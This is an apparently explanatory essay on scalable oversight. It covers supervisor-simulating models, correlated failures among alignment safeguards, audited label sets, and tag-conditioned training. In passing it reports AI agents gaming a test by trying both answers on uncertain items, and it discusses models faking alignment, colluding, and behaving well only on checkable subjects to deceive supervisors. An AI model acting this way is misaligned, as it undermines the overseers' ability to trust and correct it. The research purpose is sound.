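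These calculations assume that the owner's two models train separately, or at least that neither problem makes the other worse. If one model trains on labels that are both weak and confined to emails, the two problems may interact, which could make a plan that needs both kinds of generalization worse than the table suggests.

### When agreement is weak evidence

Suppose the owner trains one model on her reliable email marks and another on her unreliable contract marks. She accepts a right-or-wrong verdict on a contract clause when the two models agree. If each is wrong about 20% of clauses, the results are:

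| Correlation | How often the models agree | How often they are wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 14% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% |

The more often two models of this accuracy agree, the less she learns from their agreement, and if they always agree, she learns nothing from the second model.

She can't find out which row applies by testing the models on emails. If both judge 500 emails correctly, there are no failures to compare, and the result is consistent with a correlation of either 0 or 1. A few errors on emails wouldn't help much, because most would come from something other than the legal terms she misreads. A translator and a simulator of the owner give the same answers wherever she is right, so to tell them apart she needs items she would get wrong, and someone else who knows the correct answers.

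Harder test problems don't expose a misleading result if they share the flaw that made the method look good. The agents of Wen and colleagues noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often correct. In the programming test, they grouped solutions by the model that had written them and worked out which groups were more often right. Neither trick used the weak labels or the strong model's knowledge. Both tests included a harder set of problems from outside the training distribution, but methods that relied on such patterns did well on those too.

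Leike hoped to catch false answers by comparing many kinds of evidence. A model's answer should match its answers to rephrased versions of the question, its own critiques, the answers of copies trained on human labels, and what researchers can read from its activations. A model that passed enough of these checks would be either telling the truth or "an incredibly consistent liar". Each added check would raise the capability needed to lie successfully.

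That argument works better against a model that invents lies than against a human simulator. The owner misreads *actualmente* however the question is phrased, so a model that simulates her is automatically just as consistent. Rephrasing the question or asking copies trained on her labels would therefore produce the same answer. Reading the model's activations is a more independent check if the probe tracks the truth rather than her opinion.

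Software engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority's output. If the versions fail rarely and independently, the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with the number of versions. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the Knight–Leveson experiment, which tested for independence in 1986. In it, 27 programmers from two universities wrote a program from the same specification without communicating, and the programs' failures were not independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the test with 48 versions written by coding agents using 23 different models. They also found substantial common-mode failure, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026).

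In N-version programming, ambiguous specifications are a known cause of shared failures because they lead programmers with similar training to misinterpret them in the same way. Correctly marked emails are ambiguous too, and a second model trained on them might well resolve the ambiguity in the same way as the first. Redundancy can still be worthwhile, since later work on N-version programming suggests that several versions can improve reliability even when their failures are correlated.

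### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

The usual argument for using several alignment techniques at once is *defense in depth*, the idea that one safeguard will catch what another misses. Dung and Mai note that OpenAI names it as a core principle and Google DeepMind appeals to it for preventing misuse. To see whether the safeguards would fail separately, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques on seven *failure modes*, conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety.

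They find that weak-to-strong training has almost the same failure modes as the standard methods of training on feedback from people or from an AI evaluator:

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept much cost for safety | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Models learn early to pretend to be aligned | Fails | Fails | Fails |
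| AI systems collude | Safe | Fails | Fails |
| Narrow harmful training makes a model misbehave broadly | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Alignment training generalizes dangerously | Fails | Fails | Fails |

"Fails" here means only that the technique might fail in that condition. Dung and Mai say the overlap arises because all three methods start from a pretrained model and adjust it using someone's judgments. They therefore think that adding weak-to-strong training to ordinary feedback would provide little extra protection.

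Some of these judgments are debatable. Dung and Mai mark all three techniques as vulnerable to growing capabilities, but for different reasons. Human feedback stops working when models surpass people by too much. Weak-to-strong training relies on each generation of models to supervise the next, so a sudden jump in capabilities between generations could break it. A long series of small advances might defeat human feedback but leave weak-to-strong training intact, so the two might not fail together.

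The row about judging is also questionable. Dung and Mai say weak-to-strong training fails there for the same reasons as human feedback. But weak-to-strong training is meant to learn from poor judgments, and Leike proposed it specifically for tasks that are no easier to judge than to do. Dung and Mai may still be right about extreme cases, because the method can't work with labels that contain no information, and in OpenAI's chess experiments the weakest supervisors gave a PGR near zero.

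The table sometimes contradicts the text on other techniques. In *iterated amplification*, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and the combined results are used to train a stronger system. The table marks this technique as safe from deception and collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both. For Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals, growing capabilities are a failure mode according to the text, but the table marks this as unclear.

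Dung and Mai recommend research on combining debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with *representation engineering*, which changes a model's behavior by editing its internal representations. They say the pair would avoid almost all of the failure modes, but their table marks both as vulnerable to dangerous generalization from alignment training. If that happens, the second safeguard may add nothing. Of the seven techniques, only Scientist AI does not have this failure mode.

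Easy-to-hard generalization is not one of the seven techniques, and Dung and Mai set aside methods for learning under distribution shift. A failure of easy-to-hard generalization most resembles their last condition, since a model that behaves well on easy tasks and badly on hard ones has generalized badly from its training. On their account, weak-to-strong training can also fail this way. This is some evidence that the two kinds of failure are correlated, but we can't infer from it how strongly.

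A table of yes-or-no judgments can't show how likely two techniques are to fail together, because it omits how likely each failure mode is. Two techniques that share five very unlikely failure modes could be better backups for each other than two that share a single likely one. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory and uncertain, say their lists of techniques and failure modes are incomplete, and expect evidence to change the analysis.

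They also argue more generally, without relying on the details of the table, that a less reliable technique can be worth more than a better one if its failures are less correlated with those of existing safeguards. For example, if the owner's main method fails 20% of the time, a backup that also fails 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, leaves a 12% chance that both fail. A backup that fails 30% of the time, but independently, leaves only a 6% chance.

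### Supervisors with different errors

Using more than one supervisor is one way to look for independent failures. Suppose a colleague who understands *actualmente* marks half of the sentences that contain it. Five wrong marks from the owner favor a simulator of her over the translator, and five correct marks from the colleague favor the translator equally, so the odds between the simulator and the translator don't change. Adding the colleague acts on the shared cause of failure because "what the owner would say" no longer fits the labels.

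A model could still learn that supervisors disagree about this word and predict a 50% chance of approval. That is better than a confident mistake, because the owner can send uncertain cases to a professional. But if the model can tell who marked each sentence, it could simulate both people and fit every label.

The remedy also depends on finding supervisors who really do make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of AI models to multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong:

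| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Some of this agreement arises because some wrong options are more tempting than others, however the models were built. Choosing models from different companies reduced agreement less than one might expect. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models of average accuracy gave the same wrong answer to about 40% of the questions both missed if they had different developers and underlying architectures, and about 54% if they shared both. More accurate models agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. Models from Google and the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

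A low rate of identical wrong answers doesn't guarantee independence either, because two models may fail on the same questions in different ways. The correlation in the joint-failure formula can instead come from *error consistency*, which Goel and colleagues take as the starting point for their own measure of similarity:

*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

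Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong, and expected agreement is the rate at which independent models of the same accuracy would agree. If two methods each fail 20% of the time and fail together 12% of the time, observed agreement is 84% and expected agreement is 68%, so *k* = (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' own measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement, which matters if the owner trusts a translation only when two models produce the same one.

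Goel and colleagues also found that all nine models they tested as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. In one comparison, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). An AI assistant that resembles the model it is checking might therefore approve the errors the owner most needs it to find.

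### A small audited set of hard items

The most direct remedy is to have an expert label some of the contracts. Correct labels on contracts the owner would mislabel are evidence against the simulator, so they address the shared cause. They also show a model that reasons for itself what a correct contract looks like.

A few useful labels may be enough to favor the translator. Suppose the prior favors the simulator by 1,000 to 1. Three clauses on which a professional's mark differs from the owner's predictable one would shift the odds to about 7 to 1 for the translator. If one clause in ten is like this, the professional has to mark about 30 randomly chosen clauses to find three.

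But each regular error left in the training data cancels one audited label. If the owner's data still contains ten sentences with *actualmente* marked wrong, three audited clauses aren't nearly enough. She would have to correct or remove those marks, or give the audited labels more weight.

She can also use an audited set to measure how strongly the two methods' failures are correlated. If each method fails on 20% of contract clauses, she should expect both to fail on about 4 of 100 audited clauses if the failures are independent, and on about 12 if the correlation is 0.5. She could usually tell these cases apart with 100 clauses, but with 25 the expected numbers are 1 and 3, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

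She should keep the clauses used for measurement out of training and limit how often anyone can test a model on them. When Wen and colleagues allowed unlimited submissions, their agents found the five test items on which their predictions were least certain, tried both possible answers to each, and kept whichever scored higher. The researchers found that limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

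For tasks that no expert can judge, Ansh suggests auditing a different subject that is equally hard but easier to check. For example, designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as hard as AI safety research, but people have made more progress on the protocols. Developers could train a model on such a subject with good labels and hope that what it learns transfers to AI safety. The model would then have to generalize between subjects instead of from easy tasks to hard ones, which Ansh expects to be a smaller jump.

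Ansh also points out that, whatever set is audited, a model trying to deceive its supervisors could recognize the subjects they can check and behave well only on those. The owner's simulator doesn't do this, so a random sample of contracts would reveal it. A professional translator's labels also can't rule out a simulator that says whatever a professional would say. That simulator would harm the owner only when she needs a translation that professionals get wrong.

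### Training on labels of known quality

Evaluation-conditioned training, the tagging method of Harris and colleagues, shows the model who marked each item instead of hiding it. This targets the shared cause directly. The model may still predict what an evaluator would say, but the tag is meant to change which evaluator it predicts.

In their experiment on political slant, Harris and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 6,300 answers written from four editorial positions and tested it on 1,350 new pairs of prompts. They used Qwen2.5 7B in their experiment on agreeing with a user's sums. Both experiments included a model trained with shuffled tags, to check whether extra text in the prompt explained the result.

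| Measure | Before training | No tags | Shuffled tags | Correct tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed political answers | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Wrong sums that the model approved | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy on all sums | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

The shuffled tags had almost no effect, so the benefit came from the information about the evaluators in the correct tags. On addition, with the correct tags, the model performed better on average than it had before training.

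The reward scheme explains why training without tags achieved so little on the sums. When the user was wrong, the model got a reward of 1 for correcting them and *s* for agreeing. During training, *s* varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, so without a tag, both responses got the same reward on average. With a tag, the model had information about which response would get the higher reward. The final test used a tag for *s* = 0, meaning that agreeing would get no reward.

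To use the method, the owner would likewise need some evaluators who reward the truth, such as people who read *actualmente* correctly. If she does all the marking, every example has the same tag, and the model can't learn how marks change with the marker's skill. The method therefore supplements the other two remedies.

Two details of the experiments may make the results look better than they are. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the political answers, and the training answers came from a related model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Harris and colleagues warn that Haiku may have favored Sonnet's style. In the addition experiment, they used tests at *s* = 0.25 to choose which checkpoint to keep. Training never included values below 0.5, so the choice relied on some feedback from the range where the model was meant to extrapolate.

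Neither experiment tested easy-to-hard generalization, because both used only one-digit sums for training and testing. A combined test could train a model on tagged one-digit sums, then use the strictest tag on four-digit sums. If the tag reduced false agreement there too, that would be evidence that it had changed the model's prediction target, not just its behavior on familiar problems.

Harris and colleagues consider the objection that tags may describe evaluators inaccurately. They reply that describing how one gives feedback is easier than giving the right feedback. The owner, for example, could truthfully write "two years of evening classes, little experience with contracts" without knowing that she misreads *actualmente*.

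They are less sure what to do if a model treats the tag as false. It may use the tag only as a clue to how the labels were really produced, and ignore a description of an evaluator who couldn't exist. They expect even hypothetical descriptions to influence a model somewhat, but leave the question open. The owner can avoid this problem because professional translators exist and her model was probably trained on a lot of their work. For a task beyond every expert, the tag would have to describe someone whose judgments appear nowhere in the training data.
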